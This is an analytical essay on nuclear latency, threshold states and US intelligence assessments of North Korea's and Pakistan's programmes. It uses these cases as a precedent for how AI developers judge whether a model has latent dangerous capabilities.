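# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a precedent for judging latent dangerous capabilities in AI models

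## What a nuclear weapon requires and what being close to one means

Nuclear latency is technical capacity that would help a state build nuclear weapons, whatever its original purpose. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations or separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel has some of this capacity. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have had a latent capacity at some point.

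Analysts have argued for decades about when such a state "has" the capability to make a bomb, and agreeing on the facts does not settle the argument. Two observers may accept the same figures for a programme's enriched uranium and centrifuges, and neither may have seen any sign of a finished warhead. One says the state has the capability, since it could turn its uranium into bomb material within weeks. The other says it doesn't, because it would still have to build the weapon, and the remaining work could take a year or more. They disagree about how much work a state can have left and still count as having the capability.

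This is normal in the field. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) expect assessors to reach quite different answers even when they are expert, act in good faith and know a great deal about the programme. Developers of AI models have recently faced a similar problem with dangerous capabilities.

### The steps to a weapon

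A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, to sustain the explosion. Neither exists in nature, so a state has to make one of them.

Uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a weapon. Mined uranium is almost all uranium-238, which is of little use for a chain reaction. Less than one per cent is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain one. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of U-235. Uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent fuels power reactors. At 20 per cent and above it counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade usually means about 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these levels, so a visitor cannot tell from the equipment how far the operator intends to enrich.

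Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Reprocessing, too, has a civilian use, because power companies can recycle the plutonium as fuel.

Having bomb-usable material doesn't prove that a state has a weapons programme either. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (Hamidi, 2025) notes that producers of medical isotopes use highly enriched uranium, and that states without nuclear weapons held at least 3.9 tonnes of it under international inspection in 2022.

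Weaponisation is everything between having the fissile material and having a working explosive device. A state must convert the material to metal, make a core from it, and design and build the package that sets off the chain reaction. A state that wants more than a device also needs a missile or aircraft to carry it, and armed forces who can guard the weapon, maintain it and fire it on command. Levite and Dalton treat that military side as a separate requirement, and add another, a policy for holding the option open without using it. Most assessments cover only fissile material, because it is the bottleneck and outsiders can see and count it more easily than the other requirements.

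*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reviews several estimates of how long the whole path takes, and they differ by years. In 1977, a team led by Albert Wohlstetter estimated that nine states with access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany, could each make a bomb in one year. The team estimated four years for fifteen states that had a reactor but no separated material, and six or more for all other states. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work into 196 tasks and found that a state starting from uranium concentrate would need about 338 weeks to produce six weapons, or 260 weeks in a crash programme.

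Both teams worked from American experience, which Sagan thinks could bias the results in either direction. A newcomer may be less competent than the American laboratories, but it may also skip much of the testing and safety work that American designers came to regard as normal. Harney's schedule, for example, allows forty weeks just to finalise the design.

How long a state would need to get a nuclear weapon depends as much on what it aims to build as on where it starts. Outside observers often said that Japan could have a weapon in six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly put it at three to five years. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the longer one was for a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, along with a new breeder reactor and a larger reprocessing plant.

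### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors can see

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member undertakes "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

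Members without weapons also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

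The treaty never defines "manufacture". Levite and Dalton say that the negotiators understood what this allowed. Many governments would give up weapons only if they could keep an option for an emergency, and the treaty lets a member leave on ninety days' notice. So a state can enrich uranium, stockpile it and come within months of a bomb without clearly breaking its promise. It would break that promise at some point before it had assembled a weapon, but the treaty doesn't specify when.

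Inspectors cannot fill that gap, because their mandate covers only nuclear material and the activities around it. They check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. No international body has a standing mandate to look into warhead design or missiles. The IAEA uses a method called acquisition path analysis to work out how a state could acquire material for a weapon, but the method explicitly excludes whether the state intends to do so.

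### The significant quantity

To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to decide how much missing nuclear material would matter. It uses a unit called the significant quantity (SQ), which its 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". One SQ is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of U-235 in uranium below 20 per cent enrichment.

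The IAEA's 25 kg figure for uranium is easy to misread because it refers to the U-235 in the uranium, not the uranium's total weight. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 27.8 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of U-235 (25 ÷ 0.9). At 93 per cent, it takes just under 27 kg of uranium, and at 60 per cent about 42 kg. Specialists also omit this distinction. Levite and Dalton, for example, write of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which at 90 per cent would contain only 22.5 kg of U-235, a tenth less than the IAEA's amount.

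An SQ also includes an allowance for material lost in processing, so it is not the minimum for a bomb. The glossary warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Hamidi confuses the two, describing the IAEA's 25 kg as a critical mass, but also gives a lower figure of about 15 kg for a core of pure U-235. For plutonium, Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg where the IAEA uses 8. A state with 24 kg of separated plutonium therefore has enough for three weapons by the IAEA's figure and six by the American one, even if everyone agrees on how much plutonium it has.

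Moore also explains why the IAEA doesn't adopt the lower number. The SQ helps set how often inspectors must visit, and halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money. The number is therefore a political matter among member states as well as a technical one. The SQ is a reasonable basis for scheduling visits, but a state with slightly less than one SQ may still be able to build a bomb.

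Something similar goes for the glossary's "conversion times", which estimate how long a state would need to turn material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds such as oxides, and unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
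| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the processes, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. They leave out transport and final assembly, so they are not the full time to a bomb. Inspectors have good reason to assume the worst about a state's preparations, because they must not be caught by surprise. But anyone who quotes "one to three weeks" as a forecast for a particular state is assuming that its weaponisation work is nearly finished.

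### Latency, hedging, threshold and breakout

The terms for being close to a nuclear weapon are unclear and inconsistent. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, calls latency a "somewhat slippery" concept, and the published definitions support that description.

Pilat gives the widest definition of latency in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a 2014 workshop report. He counts a state as latent if it has many or all of the technologies, materials, skills and other resources for nuclear weapons, short of full operational weaponisation. That could cover both a country with a modest research programme and one with an unassembled bomb in a vault. Whitlark and Mehta use a criterion that is easier to check, whether a state has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Sagan argues that latency should mean how quickly a state could build a weapon from where it is now. He separates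 this from self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build one without foreign help. Ford speaks of countries "poised on that brink", which other writers would call threshold states.

The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* argues that a useful definition of latency must cover both capability and intent. Levite and Dalton reserve the term for capacity that accumulates as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, with no plan for a weapons option. The South Korean politicians who call for "nuclear latency" are not using the term in this sense, because they openly say they want the ability to build weapons.

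Loose usage can inflate the count of countries close to a weapon. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, and that if they also had the fissile material, the world would be relying on their good intentions. According to Sagan, the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace said 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". In the retelling, the condition about fissile material disappeared, even though obtaining that material is most of the difficulty.

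Defining latency broadly, as capacity whatever its purpose, at least lets an analyst describe a programme before determining what its leaders want. Nuclear hedging is a narrower term for deliberately keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons without building them. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state, another narrower term, as one able to make at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

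Breakout time is a narrower measure still. It is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, usually one SQ, and analysts calculate it mainly from the uranium the state already holds and the centrifuges it can run. It does not include weaponisation, so a state with a breakout time of two weeks may be many months from a device. A state that tried to "sneak out" by producing the material in secret would probably take longer than one that openly expelled the inspectors, though Levite and Dalton doubt that anyone could say how much longer.

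They arrange the stages on a single scale, on which capability and intent both rise:

| Stage | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | Over 2 years | General technical capacity, with no weapons orientation |
| Nuclear hedging | Over 6 months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Nuclear threshold | 3–6 months | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponisation and means of delivery |
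| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate parts for a crude first weapon, with improvised delivery |
| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart and not yet fitted to delivery vehicles |
| Deliverable weapons | Ready | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft |

Levite and Dalton call all the times rough estimates. "A screwdriver's turn away" means "weeks" in their chart but "hours or days" in their text. A larger problem is that the scale uses one line for both time and intent, which need not rise together. The essay judges that Japan is probably months from a weapon and shows little public sign of wanting one, so Japan belongs near the threshold by time and at the bottom by intent.

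A nuclear test is an unreliable dividing line, though the NPT uses one. A rule that waits for a test would have missed South Africa's arsenal and probably counted India's years too early. South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. It dropped the test under American and Soviet pressure but went on to build a handful of weapons. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start stockpiling weapons, or even their components, until some time in the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts, never used them, and sealed them in 1990.

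Estimates of how long a state would need to build a weapon depend on who makes them. Scientists inside a programme know exactly what works and what doesn't, but they have no experience of putting a whole weapon together, so they may underestimate how hard it is. Foreign experts, who mostly come from states with nuclear weapons, have that experience at second hand or from decades ago, and may expect a newcomer to insist on the same caution and reliability as their own states. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably an illusion, since two states at the same technical level can take quite different times to reach a weapon. That seems right about a single number for all states, but an estimate for one state can still be useful if the analyst names the starting point, the end point and the conditions in between.

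### The same question about an AI model

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, and the model fails. That result applies only to the model as delivered, with the instructions and computing time the evaluator gave it. The same model might succeed with better prompting, suitable software tools, more computing time or further training. Evaluators use the term elicitation for these ways of bringing out what a model can do. Whether a model can do a task therefore depends on what help it gets, much as whether a state could build a bomb depends on how long it has and what kind of bomb is meant. Supplying what is missing can take far less effort for a model, which may need only better instructions, than for a state short of fissile material, which needs a plant to produce it.

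Who can supply the help depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer keeps the model's trained parameters, or weights, on its own computers, outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms, which it can change later. If the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This matters because several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer has to judge what other people could get it to do with more time or a different method. But the developer's tests record only what its own evaluators got the model to do. If they succeed, the developer knows the capability is there, but if they fail, it still doesn't know how much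 harder someone else would have to try.

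## North Korea, 1993–2006: when enough plutonium was counted as a bomb

In the early 1990s, American intelligence agencies had a rough idea of how much plutonium North Korea could have separated from reactor fuel, but no outsider had seen a weapon. In November 1993 the agencies told President Clinton that there was a "better than even" chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs. It did not test a device until 2006, and the explosion was so small that *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) concluded that the country was still not a nuclear weapon state.

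### From "develop and test" to "has"

In May 1983, ten years before that estimate, the CIA wrote that it had "no basis for believing" that North Korea had the facilities or materials to "develop and test nuclear weapons". The assessment is among the declassified records that Wampler collected in *North Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2003). Within a year, CIA analysts realised that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of the capital, would be able to make weapons-grade plutonium in quantity.

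CIA analysts remained cautious about what the reactor was for. Froscher (2019), who led CIA work on proliferation, traces their assessments through declassified papers in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*. When North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, the agency took it as a sign of peaceful intent. In May 1988 it still saw no evidence of a weapons effort, though it could not rule one out. In December 1991, a memorandum for policymakers referred to North Korea's "nuclear weapons program" as an established fact.

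Froscher found nothing in the released record that explains the change. He suggests that analysts had just learned how badly they had underestimated Iraq and did not want to repeat the mistake. He also points out that the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon was weaker evidence that North Korea wanted bombs than many of them thought. The fuel in this type of reactor corrodes if it stays in a cooling pond, so the operator has to reprocess it whatever the plutonium is for.

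When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, North Korea told them that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. Their samples did not fit that account, so the IAEA asked to inspect what looked like hidden waste sites, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal three months later.

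This dispute led to the November 1993 judgement, a National Intelligence Estimate that the American intelligence agencies produced jointly and the public learned of through the press. According to Deseret News' *Dilemma deepens over N. Korea's nuclear status* (1993), the agencies thought North Korea could have extracted as much as 12 kg of plutonium, enough for two bombs under the best conditions. They had also seen craters that could have come from testing the conventional explosives a bomb needs, but they had no photograph, intercepted message or agent's report that confirmed a weapon.

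Almost every agency supported the conclusion, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the data unpersuasive. Some senior officials called the estimate a "worst case" analysis. The estimate was awkward for an administration that had promised to stop North Korea from developing a bomb. According to Froscher, three officials who worked on the crisis later wrote that nobody could know whether North Korea had nuclear weapons and that the estimate offered "precision without accuracy".

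### How much plutonium there was

Squassoni (2004) explains in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* that estimating how much plutonium the country had separated requires knowing the reactor's average power, how many days it ran, how much of its fuel was reprocessed, and how much plutonium was lost in reprocessing. All of these were uncertain. The Yongbyon reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, but North Korea said that it had run badly in its early years. North Korea also declared that a 1990 trial of the reprocessing plant had recovered 62 grams, with nearly 30 per cent lost in the waste. The upper American estimate was nearly 200 times that amount.

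Squassoni reports that the CIA's estimates in the 1990s assumed North Korea had between 6 and 10 kg of plutonium, or 0.75 to 1.25 times the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) of 8 kg. The CIA therefore counted less than one SQ as enough for a possible bomb at the low end of its range. Even with 10 kg, North Korea could have built two bombs only by using about 5 kg in each. Experts agree that a weapon can use less than half an SQ, but few of them would guess whether North Korea could build one with so little.

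Other analysts began from different plutonium totals for the same small reactor. The Natural Resources Defense Council's survey, *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, gives 6 to 8 kg as the State Department's figure and 8 to 9 kg as that of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Some South Korean, Japanese and Russian estimates went as high as 24 kg.

### How the hedge came and went

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new power reactors, under a deal called the Agreed Framework. The question of what it had separated before then stayed open. American officials went on describing the same presumed plutonium, in words that changed from one statement to the next:

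| Date | Speaker | What it said North Korea had |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Joint estimate by the agencies | A "better than even" chance of one or two weapons |
| Later 1990s | CIA, in public reports | "Probably" enough plutonium for one weapon, possibly two |
| November 2002 | CIA, in a briefing paper for Congress | "One or possibly two weapons" |
| January 2003 | CIA, in a report to Congress | "Probably" enough plutonium for one weapon, possibly two |
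| June 2003 | DIA, in answers to the Senate | One weapon, possibly two |
| August 2003 | CIA, in answers to the Senate | One or two weapons of a design it had "validated" |

The 2002 paper does not use the words "probably" or "chance". It also presents its conclusion as the US assessment "since the early 1990s", although Squassoni notes that the CIA had reported only that there was enough plutonium for a bomb during those years. Readers in Congress could not have told from the paper that the claim had once been weaker. In December 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that North Korea had a couple of nuclear weapons and had "had them for years".

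The wording moved in both directions, although Hymans describes a steady loss of nuance under President George W. Bush. Two months after the briefing, the CIA returned to its cautious wording about plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *Intelligence Chiefs Paint Grim Picture of Proliferation* sets that wording beside a statement by the agency's director, George Tenet, that North Korea "probably" had nuclear weapons. The agencies' secret judgments may also have been firmer than their public ones. According to a 2001 estimate mentioned in the Arms Control Association's *Intelligence Agencies Clarify North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities*, the agencies had concluded in the mid-1990s that North Korea had produced one or two weapons.

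The boldest statement came in August 2003, when the CIA wrote that North Korea had validated its designs without a nuclear test. It cited press reports of tests with conventional explosives, which it said would let the North Koreans check a design. Earlier assessments had left considerable doubt about whether untested devices would work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Calls N. Korea Nuclear Capable*.

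### The test of October 2006

By 2006 North Korea had far more plutonium than anyone had estimated in 1993. The Agreed Framework broke down late in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and said that by the end of June 2003 it had reprocessed all 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor. Squassoni cites an estimate that the rods would yield 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons.

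In January 2004 North Korean officials showed an unofficial American delegation an empty storage pond and a piece of metal that they called plutonium scrap. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who was in the delegation, thought the density the officials gave was consistent with a plutonium alloy, but he couldn't confirm that the metal was plutonium without instruments.

Several current and former senior officials no longer thought that proof of a finished weapon mattered much. When Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA was asked in 2004 whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them, he replied, "What's the difference?" James Kelly, who had recently left office as the State Department's head of East Asian affairs, said in 2005 that a test "would just tell us what we already know".

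North Korea tested a device on 9 October 2006. Hymans puts the yield at between 0.2 and 1 kiloton (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026) gives 21 kilotons for the first American test and 22 for the first Chinese one. No other state's first test had been so weak. Hymans concludes that officials under two presidents had grossly overestimated North Korea, and that it "remained a non-nuclear weapon state in spite of itself".

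### Hymans's argument for keeping the test

Hymans, a political scientist, treats the question as a measurement problem. He uses Robert Adcock and David Collier's procedure for measuring things that can't be observed directly. A researcher defines the concept, chooses an indicator that reflects it, and uses the indicator to score actual cases. If the scores look wrong, the researcher reconsiders the earlier steps.

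He defines becoming a nuclear weapon state as a change of kind, because even a small arsenal transforms a country's position in the world. He notes that scholars ask why states "go nuclear" but never why they "go aircraft carrier". A nuclear test is a good marker of this change because it is a sudden, public demonstration of power. He writes that "it is hard to argue with several kilotons of instantaneously released energy", so a test also leaves less room for political spin than an estimate made from satellite pictures.

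The rival indicator is possession of one significant quantity (SQ) of fissile material. According to Hymans, nobody formally adopted it, and officials drifted towards it as they dealt with one crisis after another. His main example is the shift from "develop and test" in 1983 to "one or two weapons" in 1993.

He makes four objections to counting material. First, it means assuming that other countries will follow Israel in building an arsenal without a test, though he thinks Israel has suffered heavily for its secrecy and few would want to copy it. Second, outsiders cannot reliably tell when a state has reached an SQ. Third, technical and organisational difficulties can delay a bomb long after a state has the material. Fourth, making it easier to count as a nuclear state could encourage more countries to seek that status, or persuade one like Japan, which has the plutonium, to accept it without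 having chosen it.

Hymans uses North Korea as evidence for both the second and the third objection, but the two uses are less consistent than he implies. To show how hard it is to score a state, he cites news reports about some 18,000 pages of records that North Korea handed over in 2008. According to those reports, it had removed no plutonium from the reactor before 1992. If that is true, the SQ indicator, correctly applied, would have classed North Korea as non-nuclear in 1993, and Hymans would agree. The agencies would have been wrong about the amount of plutonium, but that error is not evidence of how hard it is to turn plutonium into a bomb.

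The evidence for that difficulty comes from 2006, when North Korea almost certainly had the material and still produced a very weak explosion. That test supports Hymans's argument better than the 1993 estimate does.

The 2008 records also deserve some suspicion, because North Korea supplied them and had a strong incentive to show a small figure. Taken literally, "no plutonium" contradicts its own declaration of 62 grams from 1990. Hymans reports that the records would be very hard to fabricate, but they don't justify his claim that the belief in an early SQ is "simply wrong".

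### The argument for counting material

The case for the SQ indicator goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, whose team had estimated in 1977 how many years various states were from a bomb. In 1979 he and two co-authors argued that if a government could use nuclear weapons within weeks, days or hours of deciding to, then "in effect it has them". As Hymans, who disagrees, explains the reasoning, inspections are useful only if they give other countries time to react. If a state can turn material into a weapon faster than anyone can respond, a warning at assembly comes too late, so the threshold has to be set no later than the point at which the state has enough material. Wohlstetter added that such a state could threaten its neighbours as effectively as one with finished bombs.

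ElBaradei took a similar view when he spoke of "virtual" weapon states, able to build nuclear weapons "overnight". Henry Sokolski, an American nonproliferation advocate, and his colleagues went further and proposed reading the NPT as a ban on acquiring an SQ, or even on the plants that could quickly produce one. They hoped that fewer states would make the material if everyone treated making it as the decision to go nuclear. Hymans concedes that this is plausible, but his own fear that a lower threshold would encourage more states to try to reach it is plausible too. Neither side offers much evidence about how governments would behave.

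Wohlstetter's argument depends on the "if". For North Korea, more than three years passed between the reported reprocessing and the test, which makes "overnight" look like a poor description. The gap doesn't prove that the work took that long, since the leadership may have had a device ready and waited for the right political moment to test it.

The Hiroshima bomb is the best historical support for the material indicator, but it does little to support the agencies' 1993 estimate for North Korea. The United States dropped the bomb without ever having tested the design, which Laderman and colleagues say its makers judged reliable enough without a test. South Africa later built six uranium weapons, and nobody has confirmed that it tested one. But the simple design of the Hiroshima bomb works only with highly enriched uranium, and the agencies had attributed plutonium to North Korea. A plutonium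 weapon requires a more demanding design, which the United States did test, in New Mexico, about three weeks before Hiroshima.

Much of the disagreement comes from each side's starting definition. Hymans looks for the moment when a state publicly changes its international standing, and a nuclear test marks that moment well. Wohlstetter wanted to know when a state's enemies must start treating it as armed, which can happen without any public event.

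### What the treaty's definition catches and misses

Hymans also appeals to the NPT. Article IX reserves the term "nuclear-weapon State" for states that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before the 1967 cut-off. He argues that if diplomats began to use the term for any state with enough material, they would cause confusion about which states have which rights and duties. That is a reasonable objection to Sokolski's reading of the treaty. It is less useful for classifying new cases, because Article IX excludes any state that first tested a device after the cut-off, including North Korea.

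Without the date, the definition becomes Hymans's test indicator, and India's tests show how well that indicator works. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The yield was disappointing, perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists came to believe that another test was technically necessary before the armed forces could adopt the weapon. India tested again in May 1998 and this time declared itself a nuclear power. Hymans acknowledges that it still needed at least another year of work before it could claim a usable force. Laderman and colleagues list two dates for India's first test, 1974 (marked peaceful) and 1998 (marked military).

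A test can therefore come many years before an arsenal. It can also be too weak to prove much. Hymans admits that there is no agreed minimum yield, but says that yields below about 6 kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts. He counts North Korea as non-nuclear after 2006 because he requires a successful test, but somebody has to judge what counts as success, which brings back some of the room for interpretation that he wanted the test to remove.

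### Hymans's remedy and a reply to it

Hymans proposes keeping the nuclear test as the basic indicator of whether a state has nuclear weapons. Because a state might build them without testing, Hymans would also analyze which states would want to skip the test. This uses a method that Adcock and Collier call "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure", in which a researcher who finds the known causes of something can cautiously infer that it may be present.

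He hypothesizes that civilian-run weapons programmes are very unlikely to field an untested weapon, while military-run programmes sometimes will. An untested arsenal gives a state the advantage of surprise, and according to a large literature he cites, armed forces favour offensive strategies more than civilian leaders do. But officers also want weapons that work, so most will still prefer to test. They can hardly do so in secret now that monitoring stations can detect an explosion as small as North Korea's.

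He then examines the ten states that have become nuclear-armed. All four with civilian-run programmes tested first. Of the six with military-run programmes, at least three did, or four if South Africa was responsible for a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979. So when a military-run programme has an SQ but hasn't tested, Hymans would still call the state non-nuclear but "append an asterisk" to show that he is not fully confident. Studying how the country's armed forces think and how well it manages the programme would then raise or lower that confidence.

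Under this rule, if North Korea had a significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium in 1993, it would have counted as a non-nuclear state with a caveat. The agencies' "better than even" also expressed partial confidence, but it leaned towards possession. In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in what they assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

Jacqueline Shire replied to the journal with a letter, *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (Shire 2010). She agreed that a nuclear test should remain the basic indicator and that a rigid SQ rule would do harm, but she doubted that Israel's experience would discourage others. She thought Iran might well conclude that a secret capability would bring it regional power with less harm to itself than a test, which would guarantee isolation and war.

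Shire also finds the line between civilian and military programmes artificial. A civilian agency ran Iran's enrichment plants, but the Revolutionary Guards were involved in all politically sensitive work of this kind. She adds that ten states are a rather small set to draw a rule from. This last objection is hard to answer, because only six of the ten programmes were military and Hymans himself accepts that scholars could classify several of them differently, including North Korea's. The asterisk is a useful way to record doubt, but his hypothesis has too little support to be used for deciding which states get one.

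### Weighing the two indicators

Each indicator makes a different kind of mistake:

| Indicator | Counts a state without a usable weapon (false positive) | Misses a state that has one (false negative) |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear test | India in the years after 1974; North Korea in 2006, if any explosion counts | Israel; South Africa before it dismantled its weapons; Pakistan shortly before its 1998 tests |
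| One SQ of material | Japan; North Korea between 2003 and its first successful test | A state that hides its stock, or can build a weapon with less than one SQ |

North Korea in 1993 is missing from the table because nobody has established how much plutonium it had.

The false negatives of the test indicator are few but serious. Laderman and colleagues credit Israel with about 90 warheads and at most one test, which nobody has confirmed. Hymans's defence is that American intelligence learned of the Israeli and Pakistani weapons soon after they existed, so the absence of a test did not fool Washington. That is true, but it means that other evidence did the work. (For Pakistan, American law used yet another line, whether the country possessed an assembled device.)

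The material indicator has many more false positives, and how much they matter depends on the purpose of the assessment. An inspector who wants early warning can tolerate a long list of states to watch, but a president deciding whether diplomacy has already failed cannot treat every state on it as armed. In 1993 one official summed up the agencies' message as "the horse is already out of the barn". That would have been a reason to give up on preventing a bomb that may not have existed.

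A state with no fissile material cannot have a bomb, and a state that has set off a convincing nuclear explosion can certainly make one. But many unarmed states have fissile material, and a few armed states never tested. Neither indicator can therefore show whether a state has a bomb if it has material but hasn't tested, as the agencies believed of North Korea in 1993.

### Whether the 1993 estimate was early or wrong

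North Korea tested again in 2009 with a better result, though American intelligence would say only that it was "probably" a nuclear explosion. Laderman and colleagues count six tests over eleven years, leading up to a claimed thermonuclear weapon, and put the present arsenal at about 75 warheads. This record could suggest that the agencies were right but early.

They were right about the programme's purpose. Froscher thinks the even-handed assessments of the 1980s now look too cautious, since archives opened after the Cold War show that North Korea was hinting to China about its interest in nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. The uranium accusation, which Hymans still counted among the exaggerations in 2010, also looks better founded today, because North Korea later used enriched uranium in its weapons. This doesn't show that the CIA was right in 2002 about how far the work had got.

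North Korea's later tests cannot confirm the 1993 estimate, which was about what the country had at the time. Between the estimate and its first test, North Korea had almost thirteen more years to work and gained the plutonium from 8,000 fuel rods, so it could have built every device it tested without the material that the agencies were arguing about. The weak explosion in 2006 is evidence against a working weapon in 1993, but it isn't conclusive, since engineers can fail with an ambitious new design after succeeding with a cruder one, and outsiders don't know which kind North Korea tried.

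The estimate was therefore probably wrong about the weapon, and its claim about the plutonium remains unsettled. A July 1991 forecast that North Korea could have a device in two to five years is better described as early, but the forecasters had reason to expect new plutonium, which the 1994 freeze cut off.

"Better than even" also allowed that North Korea might have no bomb, so the absence of one would not by itself show that the agencies had judged the odds badly. The 2002 paper told Congress without qualification that North Korea had at least one weapon, but it added no evidence on that point to what the agencies had in the 1990s, when the public reports said only that there was probably enough plutonium for one.

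## Pakistan, 1985–1990: a law that asked whether a state possessed a device

From 1985, American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, or most American aid to the country would stop. The president had to give a yes or no answer, whereas in 1993 American agencies could give the president the odds that North Korea had a bomb. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush made the certification each year until October 1990, when Bush declined to. During those years Pakistan learned to enrich uranium to weapons grade.

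### The wording of the law

The Pressler Amendment became law in August 1985. It barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified in writing that "Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one. Penguin India prints the text in an extract from a book by Larry Pressler, the Republican senator it is named after and one of its sponsors.

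The Senate Foreign Relations Committee chose the word "possess" over stricter wording. According to *The correct narrative on Pressler*, a Dawn article by a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore, the committee adopted a text by two Democrats, Alan Cranston and John Glenn, in March 1984. It would have required the president to certify also that Pakistan was neither "developing" nor "acquiring" a device. Six days later the committee voted 9 to 8 to replace it with a version sponsored by Pressler and two other Republicans. The Los Angeles Times (1992) later described the law as requiring a certification that Pakistan "was not producing nuclear weapons", which is closer to the text the committee had rejected.

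Pakistan was then the channel for American aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and the historian argues that the amendment was meant to keep the aid going. On this account, Washington told Pakistan before the vote that it would issue the certifications for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, the administration had promised the later certifications before anyone had seen the evidence for those years.

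Other American laws drew the line elsewhere. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) and the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) describe four that applied to Pakistan:

| Law | What stops aid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment | Starting to enrich uranium for weapons outside the NPT | Carter suspended aid in 1979; Congress agreed to a waiver after Reagan took office |
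| Solarz Amendment | Smuggling American goods for a nuclear explosive | Reagan invoked it in January 1988 and waived it at once |
| Pressler Amendment | No certificate that Pakistan lacks a device | Aid stopped in October 1990 |
| Glenn Amendment | Detonating a device | Clinton imposed sanctions in May 1998 |

Pakistan crossed the first of these lines nineteen years before it crossed the last.

### What the agencies knew, year by year

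The first certification, in 1985, looks well founded, because Pakistan seemed to have much of the design but too little fissile material for a device. Burr (2015) published declassified papers from the period in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. In July 1984 the State Department drafted a warning to Pakistan that cited "extremely reliable reports" of work on weapon design. A month later an intelligence officer told the head of the CIA in a memorandum that Pakistan might be able to test a device in less than a year. But the memorandum also included a technical estimate that Pakistan could not make enough fissile material for at least two years.

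Officials also did not expect a test to settle whether Pakistan had a device. In June 1985, someone at the State Department wrote in a partly illegible note in the margin of a briefing paper that Energy Department experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in a weapon without exploding one.

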